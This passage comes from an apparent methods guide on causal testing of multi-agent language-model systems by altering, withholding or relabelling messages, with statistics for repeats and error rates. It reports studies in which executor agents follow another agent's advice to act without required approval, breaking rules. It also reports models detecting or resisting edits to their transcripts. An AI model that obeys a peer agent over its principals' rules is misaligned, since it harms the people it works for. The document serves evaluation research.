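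The last is *counterfactual injection*, which adds an error, an outdated value or a summary that the original run didn't contain. Agents on long tasks often summarise their history to save space, and Min and colleagues tested such summaries at 590 points in recorded runs. From each point, they continued the run three to five times with the new summary and three to five times with a less condensed history.

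Pakhomov and Nijkamp also propose an experiment, which nobody has run yet, to find out why agents get worse as a task goes on. Comparing a short history with a long, error-free one would measure the effect of length alone. Comparing healed and unhealed histories of the same length would measure the effect of the errors, and a provenance swap would show whether it matters who made them. The right repair depends on the results, since correcting an agent's old mistakes would help little if the real problem is that its history is too long.

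### The same wrong claim from different sources

The evidence on provenance swaps is better. Chat software gives each piece of text that a language model reads a role label, such as user, tool or system. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the role affects how a model treats a mistake. They planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning on maths and logic problems, and kept the problems on which the model carried on without correcting it. They then asked the model to check its work. In the baseline condition, the wrong claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning. In the other conditions, the model also received an identical copy as a user message, a tool result or an entry in its system memory.

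The table gives the share of problems on which the model explicitly said that the claim was wrong, for four of the twelve combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Own reasoning only | User message | Tool result | System memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
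| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |

In ten of the twelve combinations, at least one of the outside roles produced a statistically significant increase. In the other two, the models already flagged the error on at least two thirds of the problems. No single role worked best in every combination.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the copy helped simply by repeating the claim and drawing attention to it. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points. They also separated the effect of the role from that of formatting. With Qwen2.5-72B on maths, plain brackets around the copied claim raised the rate from 16.7% to 33.3%, and a meaningless tag raised it to 40%. Adding the system memory role raised it to 70%. So about 23 points of the increase came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, and the other 30 came from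 the role. A tester who changes a message's sender name and layout together would attribute both effects to the sender.

These figures measure whether the model's response *stated* that the claim was wrong. The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, and their final answers changed little between conditions. Each combination had only 30 problems, which Chen and colleagues selected because the model initially failed to correct the error. The experiment involved one agent at a time, so we can't assume that a payment agent would treat another agent's report the same way.

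The effect of a role also depends on the other instructions. On problems it had solved correctly, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim about 83% of the time when the claim was planted in its own reasoning, but only 3.3% of the time when it came from system memory. When Chen and colleagues told the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the memory rate rose to 70%. If the payment agent's instructions contain a similar sentence about the returns report, a relabelling test that omits that sentence would give the wrong answer.

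### Messages sent as internal model states

When an agent sends its internal model states instead of text, no one can read the message, so a tester can't find the claim about the warehouse and change it. They can still remove the message or replace it just before it enters the receiver.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, compare four message settings. The receiver gets no message, the real message, a message the sender produced for a different question in the same test set, or a message the receiver produced for itself with the same amount of computation. The message for a different question is a kind of placebo, with the right form and roughly the right length but content that belongs to another question.

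They take five measurements:

| Measurement | What Zhang and Emu compare | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message and whether the sender's own answer was right | Whether the message contains information about the sender |
| Positive listening | The receiver's predictions with the real message and with none | Whether getting a message changes the predictions |
| Causal influence of communication | The receiver's predictions with the real message and with one about another question | Whether it matters which message arrives |
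| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy with the real message and with one about another question | Whether content about this question improves the answer |
| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the real message and with a self-generated one | Whether having a separate agent improves the answer |

If $U$ is the receiver's average accuracy, the total benefit of the message splits exactly into two parts:

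$$U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{other}})$$

The first part is the effect of receiving a message about some other question, and the second is the content-attributable gain. The arithmetic is the same as in the refund example, where 80 points split into 20 for receiving any report and 60 for its content.

Zhang and Emu tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model on school maths (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition maths (MATH-500). The results are in percentage points.

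| Test and model | Total effect of the message | Effect of a message about another question | Content-attributable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| School maths, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Science, 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| Science, 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| Competition maths, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Competition maths, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

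In the first row, which covers school maths, a message about another question lowered the smaller model's score by about 6 points, and the content of the right message recovered about 5 of them. The 95% confidence intervals for both effects exclude zero. Because the effects nearly cancel, someone who compared the real message only with no message would conclude that it hardly mattered. In competition maths, more than half of the smaller model's gain remained when the message was about a different problem.

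The self-substitution gap compares the same messages with ones the receiving model wrote itself. In school maths, the smaller model did 2 points better with its own message than with the sender's, though the confidence interval includes zero. So the content was useful, but there is no evidence that it had to come from another agent. In competition maths, the larger model did 10 points better with the sender's message than with either its own message or no message, so its own message didn't help. A message about a different problem improved its score by 8 points over no message.

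I'd be cautious about

 reading much into these last figures, because the larger model attempted only 40 competition problems, once each, and 10 points is four problems.

The size of the shift a message causes in the receiver's predictions is also a poor guide to whether the message improves accuracy. Zhang and Emu measured how much each message shifted the probabilities for the first token of the answer. Some messages shifted these probabilities a lot without improving the result, and some barely shifted them in tests where accuracy rose.

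Their checks on the procedure are useful for text messages too. If the tester masks the message so that the receiver can't use it, swapping one message for another should make no difference beyond numerical error. If the tester replaces the real message with itself, the measured effect should be exactly zero. If either check fails, the software that makes the swap is probably faulty.

### Replacing part of a message

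In *LatBridge*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) replace a growing share of each message instead of swapping it all at once. Each message is a sequence of rows of numbers, and they swap 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the rows for rows from another case in the same branch of maths or type of household task. They match the length of the sequence and rescale the new rows to the same overall size as the old ones.

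Accuracy fell steadily as the share rose. These are the averages at the two ends:

| Receiving model and task | Original message | All rows from another case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 22.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen, household tasks | 30.4% | 7.5% |
| Llama, maths | 10.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama, household tasks | 21.8% | 6.5% |

The receivers clearly used the content of the messages, but they had little choice, because they got only a fixed instruction and the message and never saw the problem. Zhang and Emu's receivers could evidently answer many questions without any message, which helps explain why content mattered less there. The middle of the curve is also harder to interpret than the ends. No sender would produce a message with half its rows from another case, so accuracy may fall because the mixture is incoherent as well as because information is missing.

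*LatBridge* also shows that replacing the sending agent in such a system can give misleading results. A receiver needs a trained connection to use another model's internal states. In a pilot study, one receiver answered 12% of maths problems correctly with its original sender and 0.5% with no message. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the sender but kept the old connection, it answered 0.67% correctly. The new sender may have processed the problems well, but the receiver couldn't use its messages. A fair comparison needs a connection trained for the new sender.

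### What spoils an alteration

The most common mistake is changing more than intended. A corrected report may be shorter than the original or sound more confident, and the payment agent may respond to those differences. Texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose matching histories on the receiving model's token count as well as the number of turns. In their design, the model that prepares and checks the edits never scores the outcomes. A useful extra control is to reword the original report in the style of the corrected one without changing its facts. If this changes the payment rate, style accounts for some of the effect.

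An implausible message tests how an agent reacts to something strange. If the returns report contains random words, the payment agent may refuse because the report looks broken. Zhang and Emu use noise and scrambled messages only for diagnosis, and base their main results on messages that a model produced. With text, the tester can ask the sending agent for several reports from the same starting point and pick one with the desired finding. If the agent never produces such a report, that is worth recording, because the test then uses a message that this agent is unlikely to send.

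An edit can also contradict the saved state of the world. For example, a corrected report may conflict with a ledger that already shows the payment, or the payment agent may search the warehouse database and find that it conflicts with the edited report. Such conflicts are fine for testing whether the agent checks reports, but not for finding out what would have happened if the item had been somewhere else.

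Sometimes it is better to change the state of the world. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE*, in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the experimenters restored correct code before each one, and 36.5% when the agents had to continue from their own earlier work.

### When a model notices the edit

A model may also recognise that someone has edited its transcript. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting text that argued against a model's settled preferences. They put it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in an earlier turn. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written the text, it identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned a transcript that was its own. With the most effective prompting, it identified 95% of the insertions in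 its reasoning. Newer models may be better at this.

Testers can't reliably tell whether a model resisted an edit by asking whether it noticed. When an earlier turn was inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its own preference without identifying the edit in 28% of trials, and identified the edit but went along with it in another 4%. An unusual style mainly affected whether models recognised an insertion, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they resisted it. Resistance matters more to testers because it can make an edited message seem less influential than a natural one would have been.

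High rates of apparent detection can also mislead. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which an AI had behaved badly, but Wang and colleagues had no genuine examples to measure false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost all coding transcripts, including most of its own successful work. The software can also reveal an edit. When Wang and colleagues reloaded some saved messages, their evaluation program added hidden formatting tags, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason to think the text wasn't its own. Removing them substantially changed the results. The rerun control should therefore go through the same saving and loading as the edited run, and the tester should inspect the exact text each model receives.

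These experiments edited a model's own words. The payment agent can't directly see the returns agent's original message, so it is probably less likely to detect a change to that message than a change to its own earlier replies. It may still detect a report that doesn't resemble the previous ones.

A tester who wants to ask about tampering should do so in a separate copy of the run, after recording the outcome. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) uses instructions that warn the model that someone may modify its reasoning. That is reasonable in a test of detection, but in a test of the returns report the warning would be a second alteration.

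### Matching the alteration to the question

Every comparison in the table also needs a rerun control.

| Question | Alteration | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Does the wording of the request matter? | Reword it in several ways | The original request |
| Does a fact in the request matter? | Change the fact and restart before any agent reads it | The original request, with the scoring updated |
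| What would happen without this message? | Withhold it | Real delivery, on deserving and undeserving claims |
| Does the content of the message matter? | Send several placebos | Real delivery |
| Does information about this case matter? | Send a genuine message from another case | Real delivery, and no message |
| Does one claim matter? | Change the claim and any details that depend on it | The original message, reworded in the same style |
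| Does the source matter? | Change the named sender or role | The same text and layout under the original name |
| Does the timing matter? | Deliver the message later | Delivery at the original time, and after the decision |
| Would another sender do better? | Replace the sending agent | The original sender, with the same receiver and a suitable connection |
| Do earlier errors still matter? | Heal the history | The unedited history, at the same length |
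| Would a new error cause the failure? | Inject the error | The same history with a harmless insertion of similar length |
| Does a separate agent add anything? | Let the receiver write its own message | The sender's message, with equal computation |

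## Measuring the effect and deciding how many repeats are needed

After altering the returns report and letting the payment agent continue, the tester has to score each run and check whether the difference between conditions is larger than chance would produce. A few runs are rarely enough to tell. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared AI coding agents and found that, with three runs each, the weaker of two combinations of agent and model came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible comparisons.

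### What to score

The most reliable outcome to measure is a change in the environment that a program can check. In the refund system, the ledger shows whether the money went out. Zhu scores rule-breaking this way, using permissions, tool results and the final state, without a model judging the text. Such a check misses anything its author didn't write into it, such as a payment agent that correctly refuses a claim but insults the customer. Zhu wrote a second checker that agreed with the first in all 1,200 test cases, but both applied the same written rules, and nobody independently confirmed that those rules were right.

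Scoring whether an answer is correct is easy when the tester knows the right decision. However, this score misses changes in behaviour that don't affect the decision, such as a payment agent now asking the warehouse for a photograph before refusing. It also counts lucky guesses as correct.

Comparing distributions over actions is more sensitive than comparing single runs. If an altered report lowers the chance of payment from 90% to 60%, most single runs will end in payment either way, but the two distributions differ clearly. Some models supply the probability of each possible next token, so if the agent's decision is the first token of its reply, the tester can read off the chance of payment without running any continuations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that on a set of questions of evenly spread difficulty, using these probabilities instead of sampled answers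 removes two thirds of the variance in the average score. If the agent reasons before it decides, the probability depends on the reasoning it happened to write, so the tester has to run repeated continuations and count the actions instead. The size of a shift in the distribution doesn't show whether the change matters, since a shift from refusing to asking for more information can be as large as a shift from refusing to paying.

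When there is no right answer and no short list of possible actions, testers sometimes compare text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. However, the embeddings of "the refund is approved" and "the refund is not approved" can be closer together than those of two differently worded approvals. Reruns with the same message also produce different texts, so the distance between replies is almost never zero, and the tester has to compare the distance between conditions with the distance between reruns of the same condition. Even then, a large distance is mainly a reason to read the replies.

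A model judge can score things that are hard to write rules for, such as whether a reply misleads the customer, but it makes mistakes, so Shah prefers rule-based outcomes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how much noise a judge adds. When the judge labelled the same 600 replies twice, 98.5% of the labels matched, and the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. Most of the rest came from the randomness of the models under test, so asking more questions would have helped more than finding a better judge.

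A consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time. Kaplan's judge recognised only 77% of a set of harmful medical answers. If a judge missed 23% of wrong refunds in both conditions and never flagged a correct one, a real difference of 20 percentage points would appear as about 15. Yes-or-no labels also miss replies that get worse but remain acceptable, so Kaplan added a judge that graded replies from 1 to 7.

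### The paired design and the rerun control

In a paired design, all conditions branch from one frozen prefix. The real report, the placebo and the hidden delivery then share the same customer, the same earlier messages and the same earlier luck, so none of these can explain a difference in what follows. Zhu takes the difference within each matched set of runs and averages over the sets:

$$\widehat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(Y_b^{\text{real}} - Y_b^{\text{altered}}\right)$$

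Here $B$ is the number of matched sets, and $Y_b$ is 1 if the run in set $b$ broke a rule and 0 if it didn't.

One of the branches should be a rerun control, which restarts the run from the same point with nothing changed. Testers usually investigate a run because it failed, and the failure was probably partly bad luck. Suppose the payment agent issues a wrong refund 60% of the time when it is restarted just before it reads the returns report. The tester corrects the report and gets 60 wrong refunds in 100 continuations. A rerun control would also give about 60, so the correction made no difference. A tester who compared the continuations only with the original failed run would think the correction had prevented 40 failures.

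Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how often failures disappear by themselves. They restarted 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems working on web tasks, using temperature zero. When they restarted the whole task, the same failure came back 68% of the time. When they kept the steps up to a chosen point and regenerated only the rest, it came back 81% of the time. Many of the runs that didn't repeat the original failure failed in some other way, since none of the methods that restarted the whole task fixed more than 6.9% of the failures within three attempts. In *ReplayRCA*, when failed runs were restarted from a random step with nothing changed, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

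Measuring an effect only on the cases that originally failed exaggerates it, even when the effect is real. In a follow-up experiment, Zhu hid the message in 959 matched cases, 218 of which had originally involved a rule violation. Hiding it stopped 209 of those violations (96%) but produced 31 new ones among the other cases, for a net reduction of 178, or 18.6 percentage points across all 959 cases.

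### Confidence intervals

Suppose the payment agent pays in 30 of 100 continuations. The true rate could easily be a little higher or lower. For a proportion $\hat p$ measured in $n$ independent runs, the standard error and the usual 95% confidence interval are

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad \hat p \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

This gives a standard error of 4.6 points and an interval from 21% to 39%. The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. If the agent pays in none of five continuations, the interval has zero width, as if five runs had proved that payment was impossible. Shah uses the Wilson interval, which behaves better:

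$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For none in five, it runs from 0% to 43%.

To compare two independent conditions, the tester combines their standard errors:

$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$$

If the agent pays in 90 of 100 runs with the real report and 30 of 100 runs with a placebo, the difference is 60 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49 to 71.

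These formulas assume independent runs. Continuations of one refund claim are independent if the test is about that claim alone. If the test is about refund claims in general, the choice of claims also adds variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the variation between repeated answers to the same question, from data noise, the variation due to the choice of questions. The total variance is the sum of the two variances. Repeating the same questions reduces only the prediction noise.

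Suppose a tester runs 50 continuations of each of 20 claims, and ten claims always end in a wrong refund while the other ten never do. The overall rate is 50%. Because each claim always gives the same result, the repeats add no information, so the tester has only 20 independent observations and a margin of error of about 22 points. Treating all 1,000 runs as independent would wrongly shrink that margin to 3 points. Real data are rarely this extreme, but Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions shared the same passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

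The usual remedy is to resample whole tasks. The tester draws 20 claims at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs of each claim together. They recalculate the effect, repeat this thousands of times, and take the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Kaplan does this 10,000 times with groups of reworded questions, and Zhu resamples pairs of related tasks.

Even this is unreliable with few tasks. One of Zhu's comparisons has 240 matched sets of runs but only 12 task pairs, so Zhu adds a sign-flip test. The test treats each task pair's difference as equally likely to be positive or negative if the message had no effect. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the observed one. Twelve task pairs allow only 4,096 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005.

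### How many continuations

Before running anything, the tester should decide on the smallest effect that would change a decision, as *Identical Runs, Different Results* recommends. They also need a significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and a power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size. The usual choices are 5% and 80%. For two independent conditions (or arms) with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of runs in each is approximately

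$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses a calculation of this kind.

In Zhu's main experiment, agents broke a rule in 5% of runs with a placebo and 21.4% with the real message. To tell those rates apart, a tester needs

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.0475 + 0.1682}{0.164^2} \approx 63$$

runs per arm. To tell 5% from 10%, they need

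$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.0475 + 0.09}{0.05^2} \approx 430$$

The difference is about a third as large, and the test needs nearly seven times as many runs.

Suppose a tester wants to check each of the 40 messages in a trace for a 5-point effect. Each message needs 430 continuations with the message altered and 430 with it unchanged. Each also needs its own rerun controls, because it has its own restart point and the chance of failure can change as the run goes on. The total is 34,400 continuations, which would take 24 days if run one at a time at one minute each. Testing only for effects as large as Zhu's would take 5,040 continuations.

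A tester with several tasks also has to choose between adding tasks and repeating each one more often. In Miller's example with 198 questions and two models, a test with one answer per question can reliably detect a difference of about 13 points. Ten answers per question bring this down to 7.5 points. By the same formula, even unlimited repeats couldn't bring it below 6.6, so detecting a smaller difference would require more questions.

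Repeats are needed even when the temperature is set to zero. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of AI agents on 500 programming tasks. They ran the whole set ten times for each combination of model, software and temperature, and the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied no less at temperature zero. One model also solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 but 20.4% at zero, so a tester who lowers the temperature to reduce noise may be testing an agent that behaves quite differently from the one in use.

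### What pairing can save

Pairing reduces the number of runs when the two conditions tend to succeed and fail together. Let $b$ be the share of pairs in which only the original message leads to failure, and $c$ the share in which only the altered message does. The number of pairs needed is approximately

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{(b - c)^2}$$

The table applies this to failure rates of 10% with the original message and 5% with the altered one.

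| Relationship between the conditions | Fails only with the original | Fails only with the altered message | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.5% | 4.5% | about 430 |
| Partly linked | 6% | 1% | about 210 |
| Every failure with the altered message also occurs with the original | 5% | 0% | about 150 |

In the best case, the 40-message trace needs about 12,000 continuations instead of 34,400.

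Matching original and altered continuations reduces the number of repeats needed only in some tests. It helps across many tasks, because some tasks are harder than others in both conditions. Within a single run, it helps only if the tester reuses the same random draws in both branches, because continuations from the same prefix with fresh draws are independent.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested shared random draws by comparing language models on standard benchmarks. Sharing the draws left each model's expected score unchanged, and the same conclusions could be reached with up to 75% fewer samples. The paper proves this benefit only for one-token answers, so the evidence for longer texts comes from the experiments.

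The payment agent in the earlier example paid 50% of the time with the original wording and 40% with the new one. With independent draws, a tester would need about 385 runs of each wording to detect that difference. With shared draws, the new wording changed a tenth of the runs from payment to refusal and none from refusal to payment, so about 71 pairs would be enough. The reduction in runs will be smaller if the agent writes a long reply before deciding, and it is unavailable for most hosted models.

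In Zhu's follow-up, the benefit of matching across tasks depended on what was altered. When Zhu changed only the sender's name, the effect on rule-breaking had a margin of about 0.6 points, compared with about 3.7 for independent arms with the same rates. When Zhu hid the message, the margin was about 2.6 points, compared with 2.9 for independent arms. Matching helps most when an alteration leaves most outcomes unchanged. Hiding the message removed nearly all the violations, so the two conditions had little left in common.

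### Testing many messages at once

At the 5% level, a test of a message with no effect still gives a false alarm one time in 20. If none of the 40 messages has any effect, the tests will give two false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, there is an 87% chance of at least one. Kaplan compared 40 versions of models with themselves, using two sets of answers from each. On questions about self-interest, 2 of the 40 comparisons wrongly showed a significant difference, which happens to match the average expected here.

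The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides 5% by the number of tests, so each message needs a p-value below 0.00125. Holm's method is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next smallest with 0.05/39, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/40$, and reports the $k$ messages with the smallest p-values.

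Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0011 and 0.0030, and all the others are above 0.05. Two messages are significant under Holm's method, because 0.0030 is above 0.05/38 (about 0.0013). All three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, because 0.0030 is below 0.00375. Benjamini–Hochberg is reasonable for choosing which messages to investigate further, but attributing a failure to a particular message in a report requires Holm's stricter method.

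The correction has to cover every comparison the tester made. *evalci* includes them all, so that a user can't correct only for the ones they decide to report. Three alterations of each message and two outcomes would make 240 tests, which would produce 12 false alarms on average if there were no real effects. Correction also increases the number of runs needed. With Bonferroni's threshold, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 910 runs per arm instead of 430.

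Messages that stand out in a large search tend to look more influential than they are, because luck helped them stand out. Kaplan chose to study self-interest partly because a preliminary test had shown a drop of about 18 points, but a test on new questions showed a drop of 12. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task on which one setup of a coding agent seemed to score 0.300 higher than another. When the experimenters repeated the task, both setups scored 0.800 every time. After a search, the tester should therefore run fresh continuations for the messages that stood out and estimate their effects from those runs alone.

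### When no effect shows up

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the agent ignored the message, because the test is often too small to detect an effect. Suppose the payment agent issues wrong refunds in 12 of 100 continuations with the returns report and in 10 of 100 without it. The difference is 2 points, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +9. Kaplan reports results like this as an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. Here it is plus or minus 9 points, so the tester hasn't ruled out a 5-point effect.

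Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. When Zhu changed the sender's name, rule-breaking fell by 0.5 points on average, with an interval that included zero, but the agents chose a different action in 60 of 959 cases (about 6%). These changes don't prove that the name mattered, because identical prompts also gave different actions in about 7% of a smaller sample.

An agent can also read a message carefully without it changing the outcome, because the policy report has already ruled out a refund or because another message contains the same information.

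A null result may also apply only to the settings the tester used. Kaplan trained one model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers to questions about self-interest were indistinguishable. With reasoning off, the model trained on harmful advice gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often. Kaplan changed the model's training rather than a message. Even so, if the shop ever runs the payment agent with reasoning off, a tester who finds no effect with reasoning on should repeat the test with it off.

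## What experiments on single messages have found

A single message can make an agent better at its job and also more likely to break the rules. Zhu measured both effects in simulated office tasks, such as making a payment that needs approval. Each task has two versions that differ in one fact, for example whether anyone has approved the payment. The last agent in the chain, the executor, chooses one of three actions without knowing which version it is in. A program then simulates that choice in both versions.

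| Executor's choice | If the approval exists | If the approval is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Check the requirement, then act | Completes the task | Completes the task safely |
| Act at once | Completes the task | Breaks the rule |
| Do nothing | Leaves the task undone | Leaves the task undone |

The team in the main experiment has four agents: two specialists, a coordinator that turns their work into a recommendation, and an executor. The executor can always take the safe route without help, so the coordinator's message is optional. Zhu ran 48 tasks five times with each of four models (Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 Next and Nemotron 3 Super), for a total of 960 matched sets of runs. The runs in each set differed in whether the executor received the coordinator's real message, a placebo or nothing.

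| What the executor received | Broke the rule | Completed the task when approval existed |
|---|---|---|
| Real message | 21.4% | 96.5% |
| Placebo | 5.0% | 65.9% |
| Nothing | 1.0% | 55.9% |

The real message raised the violation rate by 16.4 percentage points over the placebo (95% confidence interval 13.1 to 19.5) and by 20.3 points over hidden delivery. It also raised task completion by about 31 points over the placebo and 41 points over hidden delivery. Executors without a message often did nothing, which explains some but not all of their lower violation rate. Of the executors that acted, about 22% broke the rule with the real message, 8% with the placebo and 2% with no message. A smaller team of one planner and one executor showed the same pattern, with a higher violation rate (31.7%) for the real message.

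Zhu also built 12 tasks in which the executor needs the message because only another agent knows where to look up the missing requirement. The real message raised safe completion from 14.6% to 88.7%. A placebo gave 22.1%, and a message with the wrong directions led to safe completion in only one of 240 runs. Violations fell from 10% with no message to none with the real one. Because the tasks were designed to be nearly impossible without the message, a large effect was inevitable, and the result is useful mainly as a check that the method can detect benefits as well as harms.

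### Which messages did the damage

In a follow-up, Zhu sorted 959 of the coordinators' messages by recommendation. Almost all the harm came from messages in which the coordinator told the executor to act immediately.

| Coordinator's advice | Messages | Violations with the real message | Violations with a neutral message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 219 | 218 | 21 |
| Check first | 713 | 0 | 39 |

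The executors followed bad advice in all but one case. They also followed good advice closely enough to prevent the 39 violations that occurred when a neutral text replaced the real message. The average effect in this follow-up, an increase of 16.5 points, combines an increase of 90 points from bad advice with a decrease of about 5 points from good advice. If the coordinators had always recommended checking first, the same test would have shown that messages make the team safer.

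The mix of advice also affects the comparison between models:

| Model | Messages that said to act at once | Change in violations (points) | Change in safe completion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 240 | 0.0 | +41.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 60 of 240 | +14.2 | −6.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 81 of 239 | +20.1 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3 Next | 78 of 240 | +31.7 | −10.4 |

The table can't show how Claude Sonnet 5 would respond to bad advice, because each executor received advice written by its own model, and Claude Sonnet 5 never wrote any that said to act at once. Nemotron and Qwen received bad advice about equally often, but it had a much larger effect on Qwen, probably because Qwen broke the rule less often without it. The figures imply that, with a neutral message, Nemotron broke the rule in about 14% of runs and Qwen in about 1%, so there were more runs in which bad advice could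 cause Qwen to break it.

Zhu sorted the messages after seeing earlier results and didn't assign the advice at random, so tasks that received bad advice may differ from the rest. In a smaller test that supplied the advice directly, safe advice lowered the risk and risky advice raised it, which supports the same explanation.

The models' random sampling also changed some actions. Zhu ran each of 192 prompts three times without changing it, and for 14 of them (7.3%) the action was not the same every time. If two of the three runs agreed in each of those 14 cases, any two runs of the same prompt would differ about 5% of the time, close to the 6% found when the sender's name changed.

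### Prevented failures and the net effect

When Zhu hid the message, 96% of the violations disappeared. This figure is a *conditional prevention rate* because it covers only the runs that originally had a violation. The net reduction of 18.6 points also counts the runs that originally had none.

| Original run | No violation with the message hidden | Violation with the message hidden |
|---|---|---|
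| Broke the rule (218) | 209 | 9 |
| Did not break the rule (741) | 710 | 31 |

The number of violations fell from 218 to 40 in 959 runs. The 31 new violations probably occurred because some executors no longer had good advice to check first, and others made a different choice by chance.

If $p$ is the share of runs that originally fail, $r$ the share of those failures that the change prevents, and $n$ the share of the other runs that now fail, the net reduction is

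$$p\,r - (1-p)\,n = 0.227 \times 0.959 - 0.773 \times 0.042 = 0.186$$

The distinction matters more when failures are rare. Suppose only 2% of runs had originally broken the rule, while $r$ and $n$ stayed the same. Hiding the message would still prevent 96% of the original violations, but it would cause more violations than it prevented, raising the overall rate by about 2 percentage points. A tester who tried the change only on failed runs would miss the new violations and recommend it.

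The way a tester withholds a message can also affect the result. There were 16 violations when the message arrived after the decision, compared with 40 when Zhu masked it. The executor had no advice to follow in either case, so the difference may come from how the two prompts presented the missing message.

### Correcting wrong answers and preserving right ones

The same balance of help and harm appears when agents discuss a question. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small language model answer each question independently. They saved the answers, then gave one copy's message to another and asked the receiver to reconsider. They tested every pair in both directions and always started from the saved answers, so no revision could influence a later test.

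The *correction rate* is the share of receivers that end with the right answer when they started wrong and the sender was right. The *preservation rate* is the share that keep the right answer when they started right and the sender was wrong. These are the results on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions:

| What the receiver got | Correction, Qwen3-4B | Preservation, Qwen3-4B | Correction, Qwen3-8B | Preservation, Qwen3-8B |
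|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 6.9% | 98.3% | 7.6% | 93.5% |
| The sender's answer | 38.8% | 80.2% | 31.5% | 85.9% |
| The sender's reasoning and answer | 80.2% | 42.2% | 77.2% | 46.7% |

In the smaller model, adding the sender's reasoning doubled the correction rate, but receivers also gave up 58% of their right answers, up from 20%. Every receiver that gave up a right answer switched to the sender's wrong one. The "no message" row shows that a second chance to think accounts for few of these changes.

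A receiver that always copied the sender would have a correction rate of 100% and a preservation rate of 0%, and one that never changed its answer would have the reverse. Both would average 50%, so the average of the two rates measures how well a receiver distinguishes good messages from bad ones. This average was 59.5% with the answer alone and 61.2% with the reasoning, a difference of 1.7 points with a confidence interval from −4.3 to 7.8. The reasoning made receivers much more likely to change their answers, but there is no clear evidence that it made them better at deciding when to do so. The messages with reasoning were also longer, so length may explain part of the effect.

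Li and colleagues also compared the answer-only message with a policy that needs no judgement at all. It delivers the full message at random and otherwise delivers nothing. To match the answer-only preservation rate of 80.2%, it would deliver the full message about 32% of the time, which gives a correction rate of

$$0.32 \times 80.2\% + 0.68 \times 6.9\% \approx 31\%$$

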